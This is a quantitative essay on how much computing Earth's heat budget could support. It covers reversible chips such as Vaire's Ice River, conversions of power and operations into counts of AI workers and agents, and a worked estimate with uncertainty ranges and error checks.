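Hannah Earley worked out how fast a computer filling a given region could run indefinitely. All its heat has to leave through the region's surface, so if the surface has area *A* and each square metre can carry away at most *φ* watts, the computer's power *P* can't exceed *φA*.

In a conventional computer, each operation releases at least a fixed amount of heat, *ε*. The total rate of operations, *R*, is therefore at most *φA*/*ε*, which grows only with the area. Filling the interior with more processors doesn't raise this limit, because the extra heat can't escape.

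In a reversible computer, the heat per step is proportional to the speed. If each of *N* processing elements performs *r* steps per second and releases *γr* joules per step, it gives off *γr*² watts. For the whole machine,

*P* = *Nγr*² and *R* = *Nr*, so *R* = √(*PN*/*γ*)

The surface area *A* limits the heat output *P*, and the volume *V* limits the number of elements *N*, so the greatest rate of computation is proportional to √(*AV*). Filling the interior with more elements lets each one run more slowly for the same total rate, so each step releases less heat.

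The difference grows with size. The table compares spheres of two sizes, with every quantity set to 1 for the smaller one:

| | Radius 1 m | Radius 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Surface area and total heat | 1 | 10,000 |
| Volume and number of reversible elements | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Conventional computing rate | 1 | 10,000 |
| Reversible computing rate | 1 | 100,000 |
| Speed of each reversible element | 1 | 0.1 |
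| Reversible operations per joule | 1 | 10 |

With a million times as much hardware, a reversible machine runs only 100,000 times as fast, but this speedup is still ten times what a conventional machine gains from the same increase.

Earley finds the same upper bound for quantum and classical machines, confirming and strengthening an earlier result by Michael Frank. For quantum machines, the bound depends on correcting errors very frequently. Over short enough intervals, the chance of an error grows with the square of the time since the last correction, so correcting more often reduces the total number of errors. If contact with the surroundings is too strong for this to work, the computing rate of a machine that relies on coasting grows only with its area, as in a conventional computer.

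A machine that uses random molecular motion can also reach the √(*AV*) scaling. Its molecules step forward slightly more often than backward. If 51 of every 100 steps go forward and 49 go back, the machine advances two net steps and releases about 0.04 *kT* of heat per net step, one-seventeenth of the Landauer minimum for erasing a bit. Reducing the forward share to 50.5% would halve both the rate of progress and the heat per net step.

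The scaling law does not specify *γ*, which determines how much hardware a reversible computer needs to outperform a conventional one. For Earth, the heat budget replaces the surface limit. With *P* fixed, doubling the rate of computing requires four times as much hardware.

### Chips built so far

Frank turned to reversible computing as a student in the 1990s, after realising how much energy AI would use, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). He and Tom Knight built general-purpose adiabatic processors at MIT. The main obstacle to commercial use was the power supply, which has to raise and lower the voltage gradually and recover the energy with little loss.

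Vaire, where Frank now works, built a test chip called Ice River that puts such a supply on the same silicon as the reversible logic. A resonator passes energy back and forth with the logic. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes Ice River as the first chip to combine the two, and reports that in an August 2025 test it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation.

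Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* measures performance by a recovery factor, the energy the logic uses in each cycle divided by the energy lost as heat. A conventional chip has a factor of 1. A chip with a factor of *R*f recovers a fraction 1 − 1/*R*f of the energy.

| Circuit | Recovery factor | Energy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from simulation | 2 | 50% |
| Ice River, array of capacitors | 1.77 | 44% |
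| Ice River, adder | 1.41 | 29% |
| Needed for a 100-fold gain | 100 | 99% |

The measured factors come from Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which also gives the chip's data rate as 500 MHz and Vaire's target as 1 GHz. One of its headings misstates the factor of 1.77 as "177 Fold". The adder is the better guide to computing, and its 29% energy saving agrees with the figure in Science News. That saving would allow 41% more operations per joule, about as much as AI chips gain in a typical year.

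Vaire had expected more. Kahn (2025) reported in May that initial tests suggested the technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations, but Clarke, in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, attributes the 50% figure to simulations. The baseline is also a conventional circuit made by the same 22-nanometre process, which is several generations old. But Earley told Clarke that the team had concentrated on the resonator and left the logic simple and unoptimised. Better logic could recover more energy. Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014) modelled adiabatic circuits at 32 nanometres and found that switching energy fell roughly tenfold.

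Vaire's second chip is meant to compete with conventional chips on performance, power and area, and FirstPrinciples gives 2027 or 2028 as the target for a commercially competitive product. None of the 2026 articles listed on Vaire's website has a headline announcing results from a second chip. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still had "a challenge ahead".

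Superconducting hardware has come much closer to the Landauer limit. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) reports on a memory bit that flips at −269 °C using an estimated five times the minimum energy. Refrigeration offsets much of the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over present chips, because even an ideal refrigerator would multiply the heat released outdoors by about 72 at that temperature.

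### One bound or two

An estimate of how much computing Earth could host should give separate bounds for conventional and reversible hardware. The heat budget and energy efficiency determine the bound for conventional hardware. The bound for reversible hardware means little unless the estimate also states how much hardware people build and how fast it runs. If the two were combined into a single range, the upper end would depend almost entirely on unstated assumptions about hardware.

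Suppose computers have 250 TW, and a reversible chip running at full speed matches an H100, using 1,500 watts with its surrounding equipment. Assume that each chip and its equipment weigh 10 kilograms, and that all of the power falls with the square of the speed:

| Speed of each chip | Total computing | Number of chips | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 170 billion | 1.7 billion tonnes |
| One tenth | 10 | 17 trillion | 170 billion tonnes |
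| One hundredth | 100 | 1,700 trillion | 17 trillion tonnes |

The world produces about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year, so the hardware for a tenfold gain would weigh as much as 90 years of steel output, and the hardware for a hundredfold gain as much as nearly 9,000 years of output. FirstPrinciples cites theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as conventional ones. If that gain came entirely from slower operation, each unit of computing would take 4,000 times as much hardware. Lower resistance, smaller devices and lighter equipment would all reduce these amounts.

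Manufacturing also releases heat, and its share of the total grows as chips slow down. If making a chip takes 1% of the energy it would use over a five-year life at full speed, total heat per operation is lowest at one tenth of full speed. At that speed, manufacturing and operation use equal amounts of energy, and the total per operation is only five times lower than at full speed. Slowing the chip further would increase the heat per operation. If the chips lasted 50 years, the largest possible reduction would be about 16-fold.

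The second bound depends less on the heat budget. Raising the power available for computing from 50 to 1,600 TW would increase the total computing rate of a fixed stock of reversible hardware by a factor of 5.7. The increase would be a factor of 32 for conventional hardware, because the amount of hardware could grow with the power.

Slow chips also suit only some work. Independent tasks can run side by side on more chips, but a language model usually generates each token from the ones before it. On chips running at a hundredth of the speed, a reply that now takes five seconds would take more than eight minutes, unless the calculation for each token could be spread over many more chips.

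## Converting energy and operations into AI workers

A bound of 10²⁶ operations per second means little to most people, so many estimates restate it as a number of AI workers. There are three ways to do this. The first divides the available power by the 20 watts that a human brain uses. The second divides the operations per second by an estimate of the brain's computing rate. The third starts from the tokens that existing AI models need to do a person's work. The results differ by a factor of about forty for the same megawatt of data centre.

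### Dividing power by 20 watts

At 20 watts each, one megawatt would run 50,000 brain-equivalents. Shulman's figure of 50,000 brain-equivalents per person is based on the same conversion, but the match is a coincidence.

The conversion is sound only if the hardware and software together do as much mental work per joule as a brain does. Brains show that physics allows this, so 20 watts is a reasonable assumption for a distant future with much better technology. The figure does not describe what a data centre can do now, and a machine might do the same work with less power.

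Even a machine with 20-watt chips would need cooling, networking and power supplies. If chips kept drawing 40% of a data centre's power, as they do now, each brain-equivalent would need 50 watts and a megawatt would run 20,000 of them.

### Dividing operations by the brain's computing rate

The standard source for the brain's computing rate is Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

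- The mechanistic method estimates the calculation needed to imitate the brain's signalling. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate, such as the retina or visual cortex, and scales up the computer's FLOP/s to the whole brain.
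- The limit method uses the Landauer limit. At body temperature, 20 watts pays for at most 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second, which caps the brain's computing rate if each operation erases at least one bit.
- The communication method infers computing capacity from the amount of information that parts of the brain exchange. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

He gives the most weight to the mechanistic method. He concludes that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, and that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is unlikely to be needed.

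The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 perform about 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP/J when the whole building's energy use is counted, so one megawatt of them has a rated speed of 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is 1,300 brain-equivalents at the central value of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, or 13 to 130,000 across the mechanistic range. A megawatt of Rubin chips would run 3,500 brain-equivalents at the central value.

The two conversions disagree because dividing a data centre's power by 20 watts assumes that it computes as efficiently as a brain. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts has an efficiency of 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/J, about forty times that of the 2025 stock and 14 times that of a new Rubin data centre.

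The comparison also shows that an AI worker could run on less than 20 watts. The CMOS ceiling on efficiency for a whole building, about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J at 8 bits, is ten times the brain's efficiency on Carlsmith's central estimate. At that efficiency, a megawatt would run 500,000 brain-equivalents at 2 watts each. If the brain needs only 10¹³ FLOP/s, its efficiency is 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/J, which present data centres already exceed.

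This conversion suits a bound already in FLOP/s because it adds only one new assumption, that software will eventually use each operation as well as the brain does. But the range for how many FLOP/s it takes to match a brain spans a factor of 10,000.

### Counting tokens

The third conversion replaces the brain with measurements of real models:

*N* = *C* × *u* / (*f* × *n*)

*N* is the number of workers, *C* is the rated speed of the chips in FLOP/s, and *u* is the share of that speed actually used. The model needs *f* operations per token, and doing one person's work takes *n* tokens per second.

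For a language model, *f* is about twice the number of active parameters (the weights used for a given token), because each one contributes a multiplication and an addition. Attending to earlier text requires further operations, which increase with the length of that text. *n* is harder to estimate because people do not work in tokens.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* applies this method to OpenAI's GPT-5, using data from 2025. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for roughly 10²⁵ useful FLOP per day, or about 12% of their rated speed. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, and the chips could generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on usage data, is about 20 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT sent some 4 billion messages a day, at perhaps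 4,000 tokens each, and other software that calls the model added a quarter to that total. Combining the two estimates gives 19 trillion.

Epoch AI then estimates in two ways how many tokens a day of human work takes. People think at around 380 words per minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the work of 80 million people. The second estimate is based on software tasks that human programmers completed while being timed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million per working day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI's final estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to about 300 million.

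At 1,500 watts per H100-equivalent, those chips need 720 MW, so the estimate is about 9,700 workers per megawatt, with an interval of 560 to 420,000.

Epoch AI compares its result of 7 million workers with an estimate based on the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which would give only about 100,000 workers for the same chips. It calls the second figure 500 times smaller, but the ratio is only about 60 to 70. Part of the gap arises because the token count compares a full day of computing with an eight-hour human day. The rest arises because GPT-5 needed so little computation. At 300 billion FLOP per token, it used 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to do an hour of human programming, an average of about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s over that hour. This is at the low end of Carlsmith's range, but it covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, so it does not show that the same rate would be enough for everything a person does.

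### Newer counts of AI agents

Estimates from 2026 mostly count agents, which are model sessions that work through a task over many steps. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the part that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They convert projected shipments for 2025 to 2027 into GB300 chips and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, which is 11 to 58 times as many.

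A benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis measures agents per megawatt by replaying recorded coding sessions and finding the most agents a system can handle at a required speed. Nvidia reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for GB300 systems running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 tokens per second. That is 16 watts per agent, less than a brain uses. But the *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* counts only the power drawn by the chips and their memory. If these draw 40% of a data centre's power, the figure falls to about 25,000 agents per megawatt of total power, or 40 watts each. For the most capable models, dividing again by 11 to 58 gives roughly 430 to 2,200 agents per megawatt.

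The number of agents a megawatt can support depends as much on the required speed as on the hardware. At 20 tokens per second, according to Forkast, the same systems handle 91,507 agents per megawatt. Multiplying agents by speed gives about 1.8 million tokens per second per megawatt in both cases, so the extra agents don't increase total output.

One agent may also do less work than one human. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what a human programmer does in an hour. At 30 tokens per second, generating them takes between one and nine hours, so a single agent could do as much work as one programmer or only a ninth as much.

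### Hours, speed and skill

A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. An AI system that runs continuously at human speed therefore replaces 4.4 full-time workers. Li and Bye make almost the same adjustment, using a 40-hour week, to equate their 33 to 171 million agents with 140 to 700 million employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

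Epoch AI's count of 7 million already includes the difference between a 24-hour and an eight-hour day, so accounting for weekends and holidays as well multiplies it by about 1.5, not 4.4.

| Conversion, for one megawatt | Running at any moment | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 watts per brain | 50,000 | 220,000 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, chips sold by end of 2025 | 1,300 | 5,700 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, Rubin | 3,500 | 15,000 |
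| Tokens, GPT-5 on OpenAI's chips in 2025 | 3,200 | 14,000 |
| Agents, most capable models of 2026 on GB300 | 430–2,200 | 1,900–9,700 |
| Agents, DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300 | 25,000 | 110,000 |

The agent rows count each agent as one worker. The brain rows use rated speeds, and at the 12% utilisation in Epoch AI's estimate, the 1,300 would drop to about 160.

Assuming continuous operation is also optimistic while customers are human, because demand peaks during the working day and providers keep spare capacity for it. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes 50% utilisation in commercial services, which would cut the factor of 4.4 to 2.2. The post estimates that there were 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026, each generating 100 tokens per second for 160 hours a month. That is slightly fewer than Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI alone. One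 of the post's methods divides the industry's revenue by the cost of a worker's tokens. This measures the AI work customers pay for, which can be much less than the chips could do.

The number of AI copies is a poor measure of capacity unless their speed is also given. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed. That is equivalent to 50 million people in hours of thought. The forecast puts human thought at 10 words per second, whereas Epoch AI uses a little over six. *Counting AGIs* collects similar claims, including one that GPT-4's developer could run 300,000 copies at 10 words per second.

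Skill is the hardest thing to adjust for. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on work its own staff do. *Our latest work* reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. If a model succeeds on a third of its attempts and someone can recognise the successful ones, each finished task takes three times as many tokens, and the number of workers falls to a third. If the model can't do the task at all, running more copies doesn't help.

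The adjustment goes the opposite way on other tasks, such as translation, where GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. Because the adjustment varies so much between tasks, a worker count is meaningful only for tasks that the models can already do.

### Memory limits on running many copies

To generate a token, the chips have to read the model's weights and the key-value cache from memory. The cache is a record of the text so far that lets the model avoid processing it again. All users of a model can share the weights, but each session has its own cache.

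Epoch AI works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack needs about 0.87 milliseconds to read them. Each reading produces one token for every user being served. Serving 870 users at once increases the time to generate each user's next token to about 1.3 milliseconds, because the rack must also read their caches, but it produces 870 tokens in that time instead of one. Real racks are slower than these ideal times, but the energy per worker is still low only when many copies run together on the same chips.

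The rack can run fewer copies when tasks are long, because each session's cache grows with the amount of text. The cache takes 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens and about 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000. The rack's 13.4 terabytes of memory could hold the weights and either 46,000 sessions of 8,000 tokens or some 2,900 of 128,000. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second when each request contains 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million when it contains 128,000.

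That fortyfold drop is probably too pessimistic for agents, because Epoch AI assumes that the model processes the whole input afresh for every request, while agents return to the same text repeatedly. In the coding sessions that *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) uses as a benchmark, the model can reuse its cache for more than 95% of the input. Reuse saves calculation only if the cache stays in memory between steps. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) explains that a system can run out of memory space while its arithmetic circuits and memory connections are both partly idle.

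Rated operations are therefore a poor guide to how many agents a chip can run. Nvidia puts the H200, an H100 with more memory, at 2,600 agents per megawatt, so the GB300 runs 24 times as many. The GB300's rated 8-bit efficiency is only about 1.3 times as high, assuming a power rating of 1,400 watts. The rest of the gain comes from 4-bit numbers, more memory, fast links between the 72 chips in a rack and better software.

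Rubin may extend the trend. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that in Nvidia's own tests, Rubin handled up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300, although its rated 8-bit efficiency is only about twice as high. The 30-fold gain applies when each user gets 160 tokens per second, and far fewer sessions can share the hardware at that speed. Across all AI chips, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) finds that the capacity to run agents grew almost twice as much as 8-bit computing capacity, which rose 2.6-fold.

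### Better algorithms and the number of workers

In the token formula, heat and hardware limit only *C*. Better algorithms reduce *f*, the operations per token, or *n*, the tokens a job takes. If a new model does the same work with half the active parameters, the same chips can support twice as many workers while performing the same number of operations and releasing the same amount of heat.

Software can also raise *u*, the share of the chips' speed that goes into useful work. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes an automated rewrite of the software that runs a DeepSeek model on Nvidia's B200. On the same chips, the new version has three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used open-source program.

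These gains come quickly. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. Operations per joule improve by about 1.4-fold per year, so other causes would account for a ninefold gain. Prices also reflect profit margins and the cost of chips, so the ninefold figure is only a rough guide to energy. If it did hold for energy, three years at that rate would multiply the number of workers per operation by about 700, compared with a 155-fold gain from all the remaining improvement in CMOS chips, from Rubin to the central ceiling.

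The number of operations per worker can also rise, because developers often use efficiency gains for harder tasks and longer reasoning. Quartz (2026) reports a Stanford study in which agents working on coding tasks used 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat about code. Future AI workers that need more operations might also do far more valuable work.

For these reasons, an estimate of how many AI workers Earth could host describes a scenario with a particular model and kind of work, not a physical bound. No known physical law sets a minimum number of operations for a day's legal research, and the brain shows only that some finite number is enough. The estimate can go out of date within a year even if the heat budget and the chips stay the same.

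### Whether more workers mean more output

Critics of worker counts object that output does not grow in proportion to the number of workers. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argued in July 2026 that even millions of automated AI researchers might make limited progress, because someone has to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

A simple formula from computer science, Amdahl's law, shows how severe the limit can be. If a fraction *p* of a project has to happen in sequence and *n* workers share the rest equally, the project goes faster by a factor of

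1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* at 5%, a hundred workers finish about 17 times as fast as one, and a million workers only 20 times as fast. Reversible chips would make this problem worse because they are slow.

Much of the economy, however, consists of separate jobs. A million AI workers who each help a different customer hardly need to coordinate. When work must happen in sequence, operators can run fewer copies at higher speed, as in the AI 2027 forecast, or use the same operations to run a more capable model. Epoch AI points out that copies of an AI could also share what they learn in a way that people cannot.

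This reply works for customer service and many kinds of office work, but much less well for research that has to wait for experiments. It also leaves open whether customers would want so much extra work, which Li and Bye consider the main uncertainty for AI companies' revenue. The count is best understood as the hours of labour available for tasks that people can divide up.

Diminishing returns make errors in the worker count matter less. If output grew with the square root of the number of workers, the fortyfold gap between the 20-watt conversion and the one based on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would become only about a sixfold gap in output.

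## A worked estimate with ranges

The base case allows 500 TW of added heat, enough to warm the planet by about 0.8 °C in the long run. Computers get half of it and use a mixed electricity supply that adds one watt of heat per watt delivered. Their hardware is as efficient as the average AI chip sold by the end of 2025.

### The base case

1. Heat budget: 1 W/m² × 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² = 5.1 × 10¹⁴ W, or about 500 TW.
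2. Heat available to computing: 500 TW × 0.5 = 250 TW.
3. Electricity: 250 TW of heat ÷ 1 watt of heat per watt of electricity = 250 TW, or 2.5 × 10¹⁴ J/s.
4. Efficiency: 2 × 10⁷ H100-equivalents × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each ÷ 3 × 10¹⁰ J/s = 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP/J.
5. Computing rate: 2.5 × 10¹⁴ J/s × 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP/J = 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s.
6. Chips: 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each = 170 billion H100-equivalents.
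7. Workers, from power: 2.5 × 10¹⁴ W ÷ 20 W each = 12.5 trillion.
8. Workers, from operations: 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s ÷ 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each = 330 billion.

Step 4 calculates efficiency by dividing the rated speed of the 20 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's count by the 30 GW that they and their buildings would need. This efficiency already accounts for cooling, so a share of two thirds would fit better than one half. Using two thirds would raise the result to about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s, a difference small enough to ignore.

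With 8.3 billion people alive, 12.5 trillion workers is about 1,500 per person, and 330 billion is about 40. The lower figure is based on the chips in step 4, while the higher one assumes machines as efficient as a brain.

Token counts give a rough check on the 330 billion. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 make up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that they could generate 500 million to 20 billion tokens per second running Kimi K2.6, depending on the length of the input. Scaled up to 250 TW, that is 10¹³ to 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens per second. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do work that takes a programmer an hour, or 28 to 280 tokens per second of the programmer's time. The base case could therefore do the work of 40 billion to 15 trillion programmers. The 330 billion is well within that range, though the check combines figures from two different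 models.

### Newer hardware and a common precision

The largest data centres now running are only slightly more efficient than the base case. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, at 1.112 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW of computing equipment, which works out to 2.3 × 10¹² FLOP/J. The Amazon site that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 818,000 H100-equivalents on 1,037 MW, or 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/J. Cooling and other overheads add 30% to the power across the 96 sites in the data, which lowers the two sites' efficiencies to 1.8 × 10¹² and 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP/J.

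Rubin, at 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP/J for the whole building, would raise the base case to 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s. Almost none of the existing chip stock is Rubin, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter, according to Epoch AI.

The ceilings need larger corrections. The CMOS ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J would give 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP/s, but that figure is for 4-bit operations and includes only the chip's energy use. For 8-bit operations, with the whole building's energy use included, the ceiling is about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J.

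Forethought's Landauer figure of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J falls to about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/J after accounting for the 320 bit erasures in an ordinary multiplier and the power used by the rest of the building.

| Hardware | FLOP/J before correction | FLOP/s from 250 TW | FLOP/J at 8 bits, whole building | FLOP/s from 250 TW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1.3 × 10¹² (2025 stock) | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10¹² (Rubin) | 8.8 × 10²⁶ |
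| CMOS ceiling | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |
| Landauer limit | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 7.5 × 10³³ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10³² |

Conventional chips appear to have room for a 3,600-fold improvement before correction. On a common basis, a gain of about 140-fold remains beyond Rubin.

### Three budgets, three efficiencies

The results below, in FLOP/s, use the corrected efficiencies and give computers half of each budget.

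| Heat budget | Power for computing | Rubin | CMOS ceiling | Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 TW | 25 TW | 8.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10³¹ |
| 500 TW | 250 TW | 8.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 1.3 × 10³² |
| 1,600 TW | 800 TW | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 4.0 × 10²⁹ | 4.0 × 10³² |

Dividing any entry by 10¹⁵ gives the number of brain-equivalents. With 250 TW, the result is 880 billion on Rubin and about 130 trillion at the CMOS ceiling.

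The first row holds only if the rest of the economy keeps using about 20 TW.

### Combining the uncertainties

The bound is a product, so its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of its inputs (with the logarithm of *h*, the added heat per watt of electricity, subtracted). Uncertainty is therefore convenient to measure in powers of ten. A spread of 0.3 is a factor of two, and a spread of 1 is a factor of ten.

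Ho and colleagues assume that each input to their CMOS model is equally likely to lie anywhere within its range on a logarithmic scale, so the standard deviation on that scale is the width of the range divided by √12. For example, heat budgets from 50 to 1,600 TW span 1.5 powers of ten, which gives a standard deviation of 0.43.

If every error pushed the result in the same direction, the spreads would simply add up. Independent errors partly cancel, so their squares add instead. For today's hardware, the four inputs give

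√(0.43² + 0.17² + 0.12² + 0.09²) = 0.49

A 90% range extends 1.64 standard deviations either way, which is 0.81 powers of ten, or a factor of about 6.

The next table ranks the inputs by how much each contributes to the squared spread. The ranges for *h* and the computing share are judgements. The CMOS spread is the standard deviation that Ho and colleagues report.

| Input | Range | Spread | Operations, today's hardware | Operations, CMOS ceiling | Workers, CMOS ceiling |
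|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per brain | 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 1.15 | – | – | 65% |
| CMOS ceiling | 10¹⁴–2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J | 0.70 | – | 68% | 24% |
| Heat budget | 50–1,600 TW | 0.43 | 78% | 26% | 9% |
| Added heat per watt, *h* | 0.5–2 | 0.17 | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| Efficiency of today's hardware | 1.3–3.5 × 10¹² FLOP/J | 0.12 | 6% | – | – |
| Computing share | 0.35–0.7 | 0.09 | 3% | 1% | under 1% |

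The following ranges are centred slightly below the base case, because the midpoint of 50 and 1,600 TW on a logarithmic scale is about 280 TW.

| Result | Central value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, today's hardware | 3 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Operations per second, CMOS ceiling | 7 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Workers, today's hardware | 300 billion | 3 billion to 35 trillion |
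| Workers, CMOS ceiling | 70 trillion | 300 billion to 16,000 trillion |

These percentages need some care because the heat budget is mostly a choice, which no experiment can settle. If people agreed to allow 0.8 °C of warming from waste heat, the budget would be uncertain only because of how strongly the climate responds, and its spread would fall from 0.43 to 0.13. The bound for today's hardware would then be uncertain by a factor of about 3 either way, but the bound at the CMOS ceiling would still be uncertain by a factor of 16. More research on transistors and wiring could narrow the range at the CMOS ceiling.

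Better data on existing sites would help much less. Epoch AI (2026) puts its estimates of a site's computing power demand within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Including this spread of 0.11 would barely change the total.

The inputs are also partly correlated. Ho and colleagues correlated some of theirs because treating them all as independent would make the result look too certain. In the planetary estimate, a smaller heat budget also leaves computers a smaller share of it, so the low end of each range is probably too high. The high end for CMOS may also be too high, because the model omits the energy used to read external memory.

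### Checks that catch errors

- Watts per square metre: divide the heat from all human activity by 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m². Rubin chips performing 10³⁰ FLOP/s would release 290,000 TW, or 560 W/m², more than twice the sunlight Earth absorbs.
- Watts per worker: divide the computers' power by the number of workers. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, a worker takes 770 watts on the 2025 stock, 290 on Rubin and 2 at the CMOS ceiling. The uncorrected Landauer figure implies 33 millionths of a watt. A result near the brain's 20 watts assumes either much better chips or software that needs fewer operations.
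- Solar area: divide the electricity by 50 W/m². The base case needs 5 million square kilometres of panels without gaps, and 800 TW needs 16 million, nearly the area of Russia.
- Peak against sustained operations: multiply rated speed by the share that does useful work. In Epoch AI's benchmark fit, chips reached only 30% of their rated memory speed. Allowing for this, for the 65% limit on calculation and for delays lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. At the 20% typical of recent training runs, the base case provides about 7 × 10²⁵ useful FLOP/s.
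- Joules against watts: divide terawatt-hours per year by 8,760 to get terawatts. FLOP and FLOP/s invite the same mistake. Forethought puts a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the base case performs 330 times as many operations every second. That does not make it equal to 330 brains, because a brain working at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes about 32 years to do that much.

Joule Post's *How Much Energy Does an AI Data Center Use?* (2026) gives Gartner's estimate that AI servers will use 175 terawatt-hours in 2026. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average power of 0.02 TW, which is 0.008% of the 250 TW in the base case. Misreading the estimate as 175 TW would raise that share to 70%. The first check exposes this error, because 175 TW is 0.34 W/m², almost nine times the heat from all the energy the world uses.

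Masley's *Let's not compare data center heat exhaust to nuclear bombs* discusses news reports that a planned data centre would release as much heat as 23 atom bombs. The site's heat load would be at most 16 GW, including 7 GW from its gas turbines, and the 23 bombs represent one day of that output. The same rate is about one bomb an hour or 8,400 a year, so the comparison is meaningless without a time period. Averaged over Earth's surface, 16 GW is 0.00003 W/m².

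Relying on a specification sheet can instead make the estimate too high. Nvidia lists a 100 MW Rubin site at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for running models, or 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/J. At that efficiency, the full 500 TW would support 10²⁸ FLOP/s, or 10 trillion workers at 50 watts each. But a Rubin building needs about 290 watts per worker, nearly six times as much. The difference is mainly because the listed speed is a sparse 4-bit rating, and partly because 100 MW cannot run every chip at full speed.

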